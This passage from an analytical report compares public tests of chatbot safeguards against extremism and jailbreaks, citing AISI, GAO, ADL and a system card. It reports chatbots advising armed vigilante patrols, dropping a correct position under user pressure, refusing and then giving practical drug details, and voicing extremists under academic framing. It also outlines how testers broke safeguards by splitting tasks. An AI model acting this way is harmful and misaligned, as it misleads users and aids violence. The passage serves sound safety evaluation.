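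By July 2026, the organisation had also recorded more than 30 cases in which AI assisted terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence, with links to more than 70 deaths (Tech Against Terrorism, 2026). These show that the harm is real, but they are public cases, so they have the same selection problem as screenshots.

Failures with very different causes can look alike in such tests. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* describes two conversations from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026). When a user expressed fears about crime by migrants, Arya, the chatbot of the social network Gab, advised buying guns and forming a patrol of trusted white men. Nomi, a companion chatbot, at first defended feminism against a user who blamed it for harming men, but gave up this defense after ten exchanges.

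Nomi's gradual compliance resembles the weakness that Yao and colleagues measured, in which trained models abandon correct answers when a user objects. Arya complied with much less persuasion. Gab has a large far-right following, and a company that wants its chatbot to express far-right views can train or instruct it to do so. Arya's advice may therefore be closer to intended behaviour than to a side effect of suppressing such advice.

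The Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the response to the 2019 attacks on two mosques in New Zealand, designed a test that separates some of these causes. Jankowicz (2026) interviewed one of the foundation's advisers about it in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*. The foundation tested 11 chatbots with two kinds of conversation. In the first, the user seeks information and the chatbot has to recognise the risk. In the second, the user expresses a grievance and the chatbot has to avoid making the user's ideology more extreme. A chatbot fails a conversation if most human judges fail it. The foundation suspected from the start that sycophancy would be a risk in the second kind, where a chatbot could do harm without breaking any rule about weapons or attack plans.

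The Anti-Defamation League found that the most widely used chatbots all rejected antisemitism less effectively in Persian than in English, according to The Jerusalem Post's *World's top AI platforms ignore or deny antisemitism in Persian* (2026). Wei and colleagues' idea of mismatched generalisation predicts this result if safety training covers Persian less thoroughly than English. If suppressing antisemitism made it easier to bring out, one might instead expect chatbots to reject it least effectively in the language with the most safety training.

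### How long experts need

The UK government's AI Security Institute measures how much work it takes to break a chatbot's safeguards. In May 2024 it found four widely used chatbots highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*. It has since looked mainly for universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests. By December 2025 it had found one for every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

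The effort required varied widely. Xander Davies, who leads the team of testers, gave further figures in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives a more recent figure. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) ran its own covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 and described them in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026).

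| Tester and chatbot | What the testers wanted | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, earlier model | Help with biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| AISI, model released six months later | Help with biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| AISI, one model, two kinds of request | Biological misuse; other harms | About 5 hours; about 10 minutes |
| AISI, newest ChatGPT in May 2026 | Hacking tips | About 6 hours |
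| GAO, four chatbots | A plan for a violent attack | Under 12 hours each |

The first two rows show real progress, since the testers broke the earlier model with a publicly known attack but had to invent a new one for the later model. The rest of the table shows that a model can resist experts for hours on biological weapons and still fail within minutes on other subjects. Davies offers this as one reason a company's test results can look excellent while users post toxic output the same week.

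GAO's figures measure the time taken to produce a whole attack plan, so they aren't directly comparable with AISI's. All four chatbots resisted at some point by refusing, removing information or suspending an account. GAO got past these safeguards with common techniques and confirmed with experts that the plans were viable. GAO tested one scenario per chatbot, so its results can't be used to rank the companies.

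AISI found that the forbidden information it extracted with universal jailbreaks was roughly as accurate as the answers of a similarly capable model without safeguards. This suggests that suppression doesn't add to the harm, since a successful attack seems to remove the protection and expose roughly what the model could already produce. However, AISI measured the accuracy of dangerous information, and the result might be different for hateful speech.

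In a public competition, the models' ability, as measured by a hard science test, accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attack. AISI attributes the gains in resistance mainly to the effort companies put into defences, both in training and in safeguards outside the model, so the rise from ten minutes to seven hours can't be credited to training alone.

### Protection from outside the model

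Filters are separate AI systems that check messages to or from a chatbot and can block them. Anthropic describes its filters against hacking as systems that accompany the model. A filter doesn't change the model's tendencies, so a chatbot with good filters can be safe even if its model isn't. A test of the finished product therefore doesn't measure how well the training worked.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) partly separates these layers. Anthropic turned off its outside filters and gave several models harmful requests in seven languages, first without a system prompt and then with the one from its public website. The table shows the share of responses that Anthropic, using deliberately strict grading, counted as helping with the harm.

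| Model | No system prompt | Website's system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.3% | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.1% | 0.5% |

With the website's system prompt, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 were equally safe. Without it, Fable 5.1 gave harmful responses over 1.5 times as often as Fable 5. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs, where Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request but then give related practical details.

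In the second column, safety instructions made all four models less harmful, Fable 5.1 by a factor of about eleven. Like the effect of the warnings in Anil and colleagues' experiment, this counts against Nardo's suspicion of written rules.

In longer conversations about violent extremism, Fable 5.1's model was slightly more willing than its predecessor to speak as an extremist when the user framed the request as academic or historical. Anthropic had noticed a similar weakness to fiction and role-play in Opus 5. The system prompt reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Since Anthropic compared two safety-trained models, the change could come from a greater willingness to follow instructions in general.

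With the filters on, getting help with hacking was much harder. One outside company spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak. Its testers obtained working attacks in four sessions, but only by splitting a task into innocent-looking pieces and having a second, weaker model supply the critical steps. Another company's automated attacker got useful answers to 2 of 200 questions about hacking.

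Protection of this kind doesn't necessarily extend to hateful speech. The extra safeguards Anthropic describes for Fable 5.1 concentrate on fields such as biology and computer security, and AISI warns that a filter built for one kind of harm can miss others. When a user asks the model to speak as an extremist, protection depends more on the model's training and instructions.

Companies could make a much better comparison than outsiders can. Anthropic keeps a version of its model trained to be helpful but without safeguards, and it sometimes gives outside evaluators versions with and without training against harmful behaviour. Running the same hateful and extremist prompts on both, with no system prompt or filters, would show what the safety training changed. The comparison would also need the base model, because the helpful version isn't a neutral starting point.
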